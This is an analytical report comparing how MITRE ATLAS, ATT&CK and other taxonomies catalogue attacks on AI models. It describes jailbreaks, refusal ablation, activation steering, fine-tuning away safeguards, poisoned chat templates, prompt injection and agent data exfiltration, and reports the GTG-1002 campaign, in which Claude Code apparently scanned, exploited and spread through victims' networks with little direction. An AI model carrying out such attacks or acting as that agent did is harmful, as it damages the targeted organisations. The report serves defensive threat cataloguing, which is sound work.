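The two people's agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.84 for cells and 0.70 for classes, where 1 is perfect agreement. These are fairly good results, but the 92 per cent accuracy figure looks less secure because, according to the appendix, one person accepted 92 per cent of the automatic classifications and the other accepted 72 per cent. Most of their disagreements arose because one of them wanted a more specific class in the same branch, so the grid is more dependable than the individual classes.

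Gemini may also have missed attacks. In 13 papers that an expert read, it found 76 of the 85 attacks described in enough detail to count, with no false positives. The nine it missed were all lesser known.

The papers came from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems and doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues compared the database with another survey's references and found that it contained only eight of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers. The taxonomy still included the techniques from the 18 missing papers, because papers in the database cited them. The audit is probably a better guide to which kinds of attack exist than to how many papers study each one.

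### One attack with 29 names

The audit found 29 names for one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, across 376 papers. The attack searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Another jailbreak method, AutoDAN, had 11 names across 259 papers. Some of the variation may be trivial, since the audit counted different wordings as different names, but it still makes it hard to tell from titles alone whether two papers study the same attack.

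Removing refusal has the same naming problem on a smaller scale. Its users call it abliteration, Iyer and colleagues call it refusal subspace ablation, and the closest phrase in ATLAS is "targeted model editing". The attack has no catalogue number of its own. A number would help because people could cite it whatever name they preferred for the attack.

The audit also shows the opposite problem, where one name covers many methods. Sixty of its classes are catch-alls, each containing at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for small changes to images that mislead a model, contains 126 attack groups. Another, for activation steering, contains 30 groups.

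Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing activation steering into methods such as patching, directed optimisation and latent steering. This division might help researchers find related work, but it would add little to a catalogue for defenders, because a company would check its serving program the same way for each method.

The two people agreed less often when choosing among 507 classes than among 24 cells, so a catalogue that gave every variant of refusal removal its own number would probably be harder for analysts to use consistently.

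### Where the audit breaks its own rules

Iyer and colleagues study only attacks made through a model's input while it is in use, without access to its weights or training. They told Gemini to ignore data poisoning, weight manipulation and fine-tuning exploits. But the internals column includes activation steering and refusal ablation, which an attacker cannot perform through prompts alone.

The researchers acknowledge that a stricter definition would exclude such attacks. They kept them because they happen while the model is running and are prominent in the papers. By their count, six classes in the whole taxonomy need access to weights or hardware.

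Because of the exception, the audit's rules include removing refusal by editing activations but, oddly, exclude the equivalent edit to weights. Yet in discussing the internals column, Iyer and colleagues cite "single weight-space interventions" that disable safety training, which their definition should have excluded.

Removing the six doubtful classes would leave at least 27 in the internals column, none with a benchmark. The finding about benchmarks would still hold, but it would no longer be evidence about the attacks that matter most here.

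The audit's taxonomy excludes fine-tuning and weight editing. The audit set aside 414 types of attack on training, which appear in the released data but not in the taxonomy or grid. That number is probably too low, because the researchers instructed Gemini not to collect such attacks. It also can't be compared directly with the 2,521 attack groups, which had been through a separate process of merging names. Prompts account for nearly everything in the grid, but not necessarily for nearly all attacks on language models, because the researchers excluded many of the others before they started counting.

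The internals column doesn't follow the grid's organising principle very well either. Iyer and colleagues define each column by a defence that would stop its attacks, and their examples for internals are resistance to side channels (leaks through signs such as timing or power use) and a form of watermark protection. Neither would stop an intruder from steering a model. The column groups attacks by where they happen, and those attacks need several different defences.

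Still, unlike a list of known techniques, a grid can show a gap as a blank cell. The audit has no class for hijacking an agent through its internals, but the researchers point out that an attacker with enough access could steer an agent's choice of tools. The blank cell prompts a developer to consider that attack before anyone has published an example.

### The five attacks side by side

None of these classifications has a separate entry for each of the five attacks, so the way ATLAS is arranged can't fully explain its gaps. Scope explains more, since NIST's taxonomy and *Securing AI Systems* leave out ordinary theft, OWASP concentrates on applications, and the Palo Alto Networks audit excludes training.

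NIST's goals describe misuse better than ATLAS does, *Securing AI Systems* gives fine-tuning and Rowhammer their own types, and the audit gives steering its own class. ATLAS could make all three improvements and keep its tactics by adding a misuse aim and a few techniques. For now, a company that wants to record all five attacks would need more than one list.

| Attack | ATLAS 2026.07 | NIST: Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP, 2025 version | Kiribuchi and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
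|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: stolen file | Short entry that refers to ATT&CK | Outside scope | No separate risk | Outside scope | Outside scope |
| Copying: through an API | Extract AI Model, for imitation | Model Extraction, numbered only for predictive AI | Unbounded Consumption | A: Model Extraction | Six classes for extracting a model or its architecture |
| Fine-tuning away safeguards | Parts of several entries | Fine-tuning circumvention, without a number | Supply Chain, or Data and Model Poisoning | J: Adversarial Fine-tuning | Set aside with attacks on training |
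| Editing refusal out of weights | Poison AI Model; LLM Jailbreak | Closest is Model Poisoning | Supply Chain, or Data and Model Poisoning | Closest is C: Model Poisoning | Weight edits outside scope; refusal ablation during use included |
| Steering activations | No specific entry | No entry | No separate risk | No entry | One class, activation steering |
| Flipping bits in memory | Poison AI Model, without mention of memory | Rowhammer, only as a way to extract a model | No separate risk | K: Rowhammer | Outside the stated scope |

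## A year of misuse accounts mapped to MITRE's intrusion catalogue

A catalogue can have a number for each thing an attacker does and still leave out what made the attack dangerous. Anthropic ran into this problem in a study of people who misused its Claude models to attack computer networks. The study doesn't cover attacks on a model's weights or activations, but it helps in judging granularity because it tests ATT&CK on network intrusion, the subject MITRE built it for.

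### From accounts to technique numbers

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers chose these from the larger set of accounts banned in that period because they had enough detail about each one to map its activity to ATT&CK.

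The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques in each summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. For example, a request for Claude to write code that hides inside a legitimate Windows program would match Process Injection (T1055). The 13,873 resulting observations all fitted existing categories, and they covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

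That is an average of about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. These figures are close, so the researchers probably counted each technique once per account. If so, someone who asked for a single phishing email and someone who asked for thousands would each add one observation.

The perfect fit is weaker evidence of full coverage than it seems, because the researchers began with accounts they could map and then searched the summaries for techniques. Behaviour with no ATT&CK technique number could have been left out when they wrote the summaries or when they searched them. The result does show that ATT&CK has entries for a very wide range of what these users did.

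| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (tactic) | 84.4 |
| Develop Capabilities (T1587), mostly writing malware | 69 |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 64.7 |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9 |
| Process Injection (T1055) | 30.3 |
| Lateral Movement (tactic), or spreading from one machine to others | 6.5 |

These figures describe what people did with Claude, which may be only part of an attack. An intruder who wrote malware with Claude and then spread through a network by hand would not appear in the last row.

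### The attacker with the highest score

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The only attacker named as scoring 100 is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques under 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

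The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. They connected it to open-source hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to let a model operate other programs. Claude scanned the targets' public services and exploited a flaw in a web server to send commands into an internal cloud network. It collected keys and access tokens there and used them to reach more systems. It chose what to probe next without instructions. People set the overall strategy and directed the final download of the stolen data.

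ATT&CK had IDs for individual steps, such as Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) and Archive Collected Data (T1560), but none for an AI agent choosing and linking those steps.

Suppose one user spends three months asking Claude for a scanner, a script that steals passwords and a script that logs in to other machines, and runs each by hand. Another gives an agent the same tools and a target, and the agent does everything in an afternoon. Both attacks have the same list of techniques, but the victim's security team might have weeks between steps to notice the first intruder and only minutes to notice the second.

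Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across techniques and describe autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. The security blog Hermes Codex reports that ATT&CK v19 recorded GTG-1002 as campaign C0062, and that MITRE sees AI as changing the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's aims. The two positions are compatible because MITRE could let analysts record how autonomous an attack was without changing any of the tactics. For now, analysts have to read about the campaign to learn how it worked, because a count of its techniques doesn't show this.

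### How far to trust the risk score

Anthropic calculates the score by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help, and how far the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm |

Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to catch incomplete attacks. For example, an account whose owner has built working malware but hasn't used it might get 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding these gives 50, whereas multiplying them would give zero. The score therefore measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

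The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second, even though the median number of techniques stayed at 16. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise.

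Anthropic selected the accounts, designed the score and supplied most of the judgements behind it. Claude graded the users' technical skill. The selection may also have weakened the correlation, because accounts left out for lack of recorded detail probably had few recorded techniques, and narrowing the range usually makes a correlation smaller. The figure of 0.27 therefore describes Anthropic's measure of concern in Anthropic's sample, and another company might get a different one. The example of GTG-1002 doesn't depend on the score, because its break-ins were serious by any standard.

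The kind of technique was more informative than the number of techniques. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference may come from the scoring method, since someone working inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact. The researchers checked whether their grades for technical skill were distorting the results, and removing them barely changed the ranking. They don't report a similar check for impact.

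### The same problem with a model's safeguards

Technique numbers can also leave out what somebody did to a model before using it. Suppose two gangs send phishing emails to a hospital. One gang writes them with a commercial chatbot, and the other uses a model it downloaded and edited to remove its refusals. An analyst could record both cases in ATT&CK as Obtain Capabilities (T1588), Generate Content (T1683) and Phishing (T1566).

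Only the first gang has a provider that can close its account. The three numbers are the same in both cases, so an investigator with only the numbers wouldn't know whether there was a provider to call. A government agency couldn't learn from counts of Obtain Capabilities whether criminals were turning to models without safeguards.

The ATLAS entry for obtaining generative AI, AML.T0016.002, at least mentions models with their safeguards removed in its description. But the same number also covers models with their safeguards intact, so the analyst has to add a note to record which kind the attacker obtained.

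These two omissions probably need different solutions. Almost any technique can be part of an automated attack, so a label that analysts could attach to any entry would suit GTG-1002 better than a new technique. Removing a model's safeguards is a separate act, so it should have its own technique number.

### Would two analysts choose the same number?

Totals like Anthropic's are comparable with other people's only if everyone assigns technique numbers in much the same way. Threat intelligence analysts routinely turn written reports into these numbers, and the programme for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference on the catalogue, includes a talk on doing it by hand and with AI. Guru and colleagues don't say whether people or a model assigned their numbers, or how often two analysts would have agreed.

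The audit by Iyer and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. When choosing among its 507 classes, two people agreed about 70 per cent of the time and two language models 63 per cent. Anthropic's researchers used a similar number of categories, 482. Agreement on ordinary intrusions could well be higher, though, because the audit concerned attacks on AI systems and used a new taxonomy, while analysts have had more than a decade to get used to ATT&CK.

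If Anthropic's numbers were no more consistent than the audit's, the broad pattern would probably still hold, because malware development is much more common in the data than lateral movement. The small changes would be less reliable. Between the two halves of the year, Account Discovery (T1087) rose by 8.9 per cent and Automated Exfiltration (T1020) by 6.2 per cent, and a modest change in how analysts distinguished neighbouring techniques could produce differences of that size.

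A perfect fit doesn't show that the numbers are consistent either. An analyst choosing from hundreds of entries will usually find one that is close enough, and a colleague may choose a different one.

MITRE also revises the catalogue. By the time Anthropic published the study in June, MITRE had replaced version 18 with a version without Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in the study. According to Hermes Codex, MITRE had also restructured Impair Defenses (T1562), which 54.9 per cent of the accounts used, under a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). Anyone who repeats the study with the current version will have to convert the old numbers before comparing results.

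### The AI techniques ATT&CK added in 2026

MITRE added several entries about AI in v19, released on 28 April, and in v20, released on 13 October.

| Release | Entry | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| v19 | Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Uses a chatbot or similar service to research targets |
| v19 | Generate Content (T1683) | Produces lures, false identities or fake recordings, with or without AI |
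| v20 | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | Gives an AI system malicious instructions directly |
| v20 | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Hides the instructions in material that the system will read |
| v20 | Data theft through AI agents | Uses an AI agent to get data out |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, gives the full descriptions of the v19 entries in *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. Generate Content has separate sub-techniques for written and audio-visual material. It excludes malicious code, which MITRE's *Generate Content* assigns to other entries, including Develop Capabilities. AI also comes up in new entries on other subjects, including one on invisible text characters, which attackers can use to hide prompt injections in an email.

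The data-theft entry in the table comes from *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report on v20. The same report lists a new entry for stealing app-specific passwords, which can let an intruder bypass a second login check. Rees also marks Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696) as new. Alongside the techniques, MITRE added a campaign record for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

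None of these additions concerns a model's weights or activations. The prompt-injection entries cover attacks on an AI system in which the attacker changes only what the model reads. The two v19 entries cover attacks carried out with AI, like those in Anthropic's study.

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) is still a helpful precedent. MITRE warns that much of this activity happens where the target can't see it and that preventive controls can't easily stop it, but lists it anyway. The entry gives examples from two hacking groups, APT42 and Kimsuky, and advises defenders to look for later stages of the attack. MITRE could list the use of a model without safeguards in the same way, at least where an attack on a network follows. It would probably want a public report of a known group doing this first, because ATT&CK relies mainly on reported incidents.

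## How entries are added and how coverage is scored

MITRE has added many entries to ATLAS since September 2025, and most of them describe attacks on AI agents. Attacks on weights and activations still share older entries or have none. The choice of contributors explains only part of this pattern.

### Who supplied the new entries

MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in its September 2025 release of ATLAS. By November there were 84 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI.

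Fourteen of the September additions came from a collaboration between MITRE and Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. They adapted entries from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, a list of attacks Zenity had already published, into seven techniques and seven sub-techniques.

One of them is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Suppose an assistant can read a company's documents and send email. An attacker who gets instructions to it tells it to email a confidential figure to an outside address. The assistant uses the company's own mail system, so the theft looks like ordinary work. Another entry, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, concerns what an assistant remembers from one conversation to the next. It doesn't cover bit flips, though its name might suggest that it does.

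The Secure AI project, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024, is a second source of entries. The sixteen organisations that contributed to the phase ending in April 2026 include Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet, five banks and a hospital operator. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Zenity may have worked on some of the same entries, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

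MITRE also looks for techniques in recent incidents. In early 2026 it studied attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks without continuous supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the incidents to ATLAS entries, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for techniques that attackers relied on repeatedly. A defence against one of those techniques would interrupt several attacks.

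The Secure AI project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques. A researcher who thinks steering should have its own technique ID can therefore submit an entry, and if MITRE agreed, it could publish the entry within weeks.

### What the additions cover

MITRE gives each entry in release 2026.07 a creation date. Eleven of the entries numbered up to AML.T0054 (LLM Jailbreak) have a creation date after September 2025.

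| Created | Entry | Platforms | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | Agentic AI | Demonstrated |
| 30 January 2026 | Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Agentic AI | Realized |
| 30 January 2026 | Malicious Link | Enterprise | Demonstrated |
| 30 March 2026 | AI Service Proxies | Enterprise | Realized |
| 30 March 2026 | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool | Agentic AI | Realized |
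| 30 March 2026 | Excessive Queries | Predictive, Generative and Agentic AI | Feasible |
| 30 March 2026 | Resource-Intensive Queries | Predictive, Generative and Agentic AI | Feasible |
| 30 March 2026 | Agentic Resource Consumption | Agentic AI | Feasible |
| 22 April 2026 | AI Agent Configuration | Agentic AI | Demonstrated |
| 22 April 2026 | Deepfake-Assisted Phishing | Enterprise | Feasible |
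| 31 July 2026 | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Generative and Agentic AI | Demonstrated |

Five of the eleven entries apply only to agents, and none involves changing weights or activations. AI Service Proxies comes closest, because companies have used these resellers to imitate a model.

The dates aren't completely reliable. MITRE's release notes list the triggered form of prompt injection among the September additions, but the data file dates it to November. With that entry counted once, the September release and the rest of the table contain 25 additions. Nineteen are about agents, and none is about weights or activations.

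That count stops at AML.T0054, and MITRE normally gives completely new techniques higher numbers. Names such as AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) suggest that many of the higher-numbered techniques also involve agents, but steering has no entry among them either.

MITRE seems to have covered the removal of safeguards in older entries. LLM Jailbreak dates from October 2023 and Generative AI from March 2025. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no match for it in June 2025, so either they missed a sentence in one of those entries or MITRE added it later. An extended description helps an analyst who reads the whole entry, but it doesn't add a box to a coverage chart.

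### An entry for tampered prompt templates

The last entry in the table, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), is the most useful one to compare with the missing entries. Like steering, the tampering it covers changes how a model behaves without changing its weights, and may escape a check of those weights.

A language model takes one continuous piece of text as input. A chat program therefore has to join the standing instructions, the earlier messages and the latest question, and add markers showing where each begins. A chat template specifies how to do this. Some file formats, such as GGUF, can store the template in the same file as the weights.

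Suppose a small firm downloads a model to answer customers' questions about savings. The original template puts the firm's instructions first, then the customer's question, then a marker that prompts the model to reply. An attacker has published a copy of the model with a slightly longer template that adds an instruction to recommend a particular bank whenever a question contains the word "savings". The model is likely to follow this instruction because it appears among the firm's own. The model behaves normally on other subjects, so a quick test would probably miss the change.

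Comparing only the weights with the original would also miss an extra instruction in the template. But a template is a short piece of readable code, so an engineer could open it and find the instruction, which nobody can do with billions of weights. This difference in how defenders can detect the attack justifies a separate entry under the test that Strom and colleagues set for ATT&CK.

MITRE's description also covers changes to embedded system instructions, tokenizer settings, and the format in which a model calls other programs. MITRE labels the entry Demonstrated but lists no references for it, so a reader can't tell who demonstrated the attack, on which models, or how often it worked. Poison AI Model has no references either.

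MITRE had to rewrite the parent technique's definition to fit the new entry. The earlier definition is still available on *Manipulate AI Model*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences. It describes manipulating the model directly, for example by changing its weights or architecture or by embedding malware. The July version adds the model's "bundled components" and the logic that constructs prompts. An entry for steering would need the same kind of change.

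Templates may have got their own entry, while the removal of safeguards is still spread over several, because their absence was easier to notice. Before July, none of the three sub-techniques under Manipulate AI Model covered a template. An analyst looking for retraining, however, finds several entries that partly fit, picks one, and may never report a gap.

An attack through a template also has a clear victim, the firm that downloads the file, whereas retraining a private copy may have none. But neither reason explains the treatment of steering, since an intruder who steers a company's model has a victim, yet no entry closely matches the attack. Perhaps nobody has proposed one, or MITRE hasn't yet seen a demonstration it considers realistic enough. The entry for templates includes no reasoning that would help decide between these explanations.

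### How companies use the numbers

Security teams often show their coverage of ATT&CK as a heat map. They colour each technique on the chart green if they have a rule meant to detect it and red if they don't. A manager can understand the result in seconds, and an engineer can use it to decide what to work on next.

Public bodies use the same measure. The Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC) publishes a *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*. Under this baseline, monitoring tools should regularly run both built-in and custom detection rules. It points readers to Sigma, a public collection of such rules in a common format.

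Companies also use coverage to sell products. In its *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026), Gray Swan, which tests and protects AI systems, claims direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics (93 per cent), 83 per cent of "key techniques", and 6 of the 14 agent techniques added in 2025. It defines direct coverage as automated and ready for production.

These are a vendor's claims about its own products, and the percentages depend heavily on what the vendor counts. The vendor's map puts some techniques in a separate out-of-scope category because the vendor considers them part of traditional security. Leaving those out may be fair for a company that doesn't sell network security, but it can raise the score. The 83 per cent also depends on which techniques count as key.

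The map was already out of date when Gray Swan published it in February. It uses a version of the catalogue with 14 tactics and 66 techniques, whereas Vectra AI counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques as of November. The same 13 tactics would be 81 per cent of 16. The effect on technique scores could be larger. A product that covered 55 techniques would score 83 per cent if the total were 66, but 65 per cent if it were 84. A buyer comparing two products therefore needs to know which release each vendor used.

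Buyers can also look at MITRE's product tests, the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which MITRE imitates known attackers and records what each product detects. CrowdStrike says its product achieved "perfect coverage" in the 2025 round. A perfect score may be less desirable than it sounds, and *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, a guide for buyers from the research firm Forrester, uses File and Directory Discovery as an example. An intruder searching for a model's weight file would use this technique, but employees also browse folders all day. If a product raised an alert each time, the alert that mattered would be hard to find.

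Participation in the enterprise round of these tests fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said that MITRE makes the test harder each year and conceded that it may have gone too far. The participation figures don't show whether vendors left because the test was expensive, because they thought it unrealistic, or because they feared a poor result.

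CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several others have since joined PIVOT, a test run by the British company SE Labs. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. PIVOT follows each simulated attack from start to finish and records what the product's response achieved. A product that detects an intruder but lets them move to another machine gets a different result from one that stops them, a difference that a count of detected techniques can easily miss.

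### What a green box leaves out

Feffer (2026), of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, makes much the same criticism of heat maps in *Beyond the Heatmap*. She points out that two organisations can both show a technique in green but have very different defences against it. Her team therefore divides each technique into implementations, meaning ways of carrying it out that leave different traces.

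Her example is an intruder who sets a Windows computer to run a program at a chosen time. The intruder can use the PowerShell command language, run a tool called schtasks.exe, load a task definition from a file, or change the Windows registry directly. ATT&CK lists all four methods under one technique number, T1053.005. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two of them, the team's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8.

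Suppose a team has rules for ten techniques with eight implementations each, and the rules detect two implementations of each technique. The team's heat map is completely green, but the rules detect only 20 of the 80 implementations.

Feffer's team also scores the quality of each detection rule on two measures. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the rule. A rule that looks for a file called mimikatz.exe is not very robust, because an attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that fires whenever someone opens a folder would be hard to avoid but not at all precise.

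The team built a program that reads Sigma rules and calculates all three scores. A language model helped to compile the list of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public set of small attack tests. The total of eight therefore includes only known methods, and an attacker may use one that isn't listed. The program's detailed information about logs covers only two Windows sources so far.

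The Center for Threat-Informed Defense then tried the approach on 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. It says the study shows why the depth and quality of detection can't be judged from a rule's ATT&CK number alone. A follow-up examined the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to China, and found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision. These findings are more persuasive because MITRE published them despite its interest in ATT&CK's reputation.

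A rule can also stop working without anybody noticing. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on a study by the security company Conifers of 14,652 detections among its own customers. In the average organisation, 47 per cent of detections needed attention. Some contained a condition that could never be true, while others searched the wrong table or relied on a log that had stopped arriving. All of them still appeared as deployed on the coverage chart.

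The 47 per cent also includes duplicate rules and rules that fire too often, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of all attacks would go unnoticed. Conifers recommends using AI to find and close the gaps, so it benefits if the result alarms customers. Still, the faults are specific enough that an organisation can check for them itself by safely carrying out each technique and seeing whether the rule fires.

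All these studies concern ordinary intrusions, but implementation coverage would also be useful for ATLAS. For example, LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) could be counted as having four implementations: rewording a prompt, generating a nonsense string by computer, retraining the model and editing its weights. A filter on incoming prompts might detect the first two. Its vendor could then colour the technique's box green, even though an intruder who had retrained the model could ask for harmful help without a jailbreak prompt. A filter that blocked harmful subjects might still catch the request, but neither filter would detect the change to the model. Reporting coverage as 2/4 would make this gap much clearer to a buyer.

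### The missing link to defences

MITRE could also help defenders by connecting the attack to particular countermeasures. D3FEND makes these connections through artifacts, the things an attacker or defender acts on, such as a file, a running process or a password. If an attack changes a file and a countermeasure checks files, D3FEND can link the countermeasure to the attack as possibly relevant.

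In August 2026, D3FEND's page for Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) listed no artifacts, so D3FEND had nothing to infer a defence from. MITRE invited readers to contribute artifacts. ATLAS does list mitigations for Poison AI Model, but someone who starts from D3FEND won't find them.

The page would be fairly easy to fill in for some attacks. MITRE could list the model file as the artifact for retraining, editing and template tampering; the serving program for steering; and memory for bit flips. If it listed only "AI model", defenders wouldn't know which of these to check.

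### Do incentives explain the gaps?

The gaps may exist because entries follow incidents with identifiable victims. When a company reports that it has lost data, journalists and investigators write about it and MITRE has something to cite, whereas a person who edits a model at home doesn't report it.

The recent additions only partly support this. MITRE labels three of the eleven entries in the table as Realized and four as Feasible, so an attack doesn't need a known incident to be added to ATLAS. But the labels may understate the evidence. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, although the entry's description cites many reported cases, including a fake video call said to have cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

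Whether an attack gets its own entry seems to depend more on whether it has a victim than on whether it has occurred in an incident. Most of the new entries describe something an attacker does to an organisation, such as running up its computing bill or misusing its agent. But having a victim isn't enough, since bit-flipping has one and doesn't have its own entry.

Another explanation is that contributors write up what they study or sell. Zenity, which sells agent security, supplied agent techniques. Most of the sixteen Secure AI members are companies that use AI or protect those that do. Microsoft, a member, also develops models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't members. A bank with an assistant connected to its email has good reason to worry about hidden instructions and much less reason to study refusal directions.

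This probably did influence what MITRE received. But agents were also a growing target, so the agent entries were not necessarily a mistake. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a study of prompt injection, mention working attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections on the web rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. A disinterested editor would also have added agent techniques in this period, so the growth in agent entries is weak evidence of bias. The lack of contributors who specialise in model internals better explains what is missing.

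A report from an AI developer can lead to an entry even when the developer isn't a project member, as when AI Service Proxies followed Anthropic's post on distillation. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish, since others were copying its model. Developers have less to gain from publicising how easy it is to remove the safeguards from a model they have just released, although independent researchers have documented this thoroughly.

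A third possibility is that coverage scores encourage the addition of entries that products can easily cover. If companies choose products by coverage percentage, vendors have a reason to want techniques that their products already detect. Nothing in the evidence shows that this has affected which entries MITRE accepts. AI Service Proxies does not look easy to cover, because the victim can't see most of the reseller's business. Gray Swan claims to cover fewer than half of the 14 agent techniques in its own map, so those additions made its coverage look worse.

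Once an entry exists, scores and ready-made tests may have more influence on what people do. The Secure AI project has begun writing tests that imitate attacks on AI systems, and its first scenarios involve prompt injection against company chatbots. These are a sensible place to start because any company with a chatbot can run them, but they also mean that prompt injection will be easier to test than a change to the serving program. The Palo Alto Networks audit found a similar imbalance in benchmarks, since none of the six it examined covered attacks on model internals.

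Damianakis and Psounis found that this can matter even among attacks that use only text. They compared common benchmarks with the entries in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people adapted their attacks to the defences. The contestants favoured methods that the benchmarks undersample. Their incentives differed from those of criminals, but real attackers also have reason to try methods that a defender hasn't tested.

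### Would more entries help?

MITRE has a good argument for keeping ATT&CK "grounded in real-world observations", because defenders already struggle with the attacks they know about. Conifers found that its average customer had reliable protection against only 64 per cent of the ATT&CK techniques relevant to that customer. Adding dozens of laboratory attacks to ATT&CK could easily draw effort away from stopping the ordinary intrusions that someone would use to steal a model.

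The argument is much weaker for ATLAS because it labels techniques by maturity. The Secure AI project added a filter for these labels to the ATLAS website, so a defender with little time can view only techniques that real attackers have used. An entry for steering or bit-flipping labelled Feasible would therefore take up almost none of that defender's time.

The cases examined here suggest adding only about five entries to ATLAS, for parameter recovery, retraining away safeguards, editing them out, steering and bit-flipping. Five more entries would make the catalogue little harder to use. MITRE added almost three times as many about agents in September 2025 alone, and ATT&CK remains widely used with 706 techniques and sub-techniques in its Enterprise part, by MITRE's totals for version 20.

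A number is also useful to people who never calculate a coverage score. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise, and it recommends ATLAS for thinking through threats. If steering were listed under Manipulate AI Model, an engineer reading that entry might ask whether anyone checks the serving program, a question the engineer would now have to think of unprompted.

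MITRE could keep its broad entries and list implementations beneath them, as Feffer's team has done for ATT&CK. This would show buyers what a product detects without lengthening the chart. Copying the format would not be enough, however, because the ATT&CK version works only where actions are logged, and Windows already records many of the actions an intruder takes. For steering, someone would first have to find out which logs, if any, record changes to a model's activations, and persuade developers of serving software to add the missing ones.
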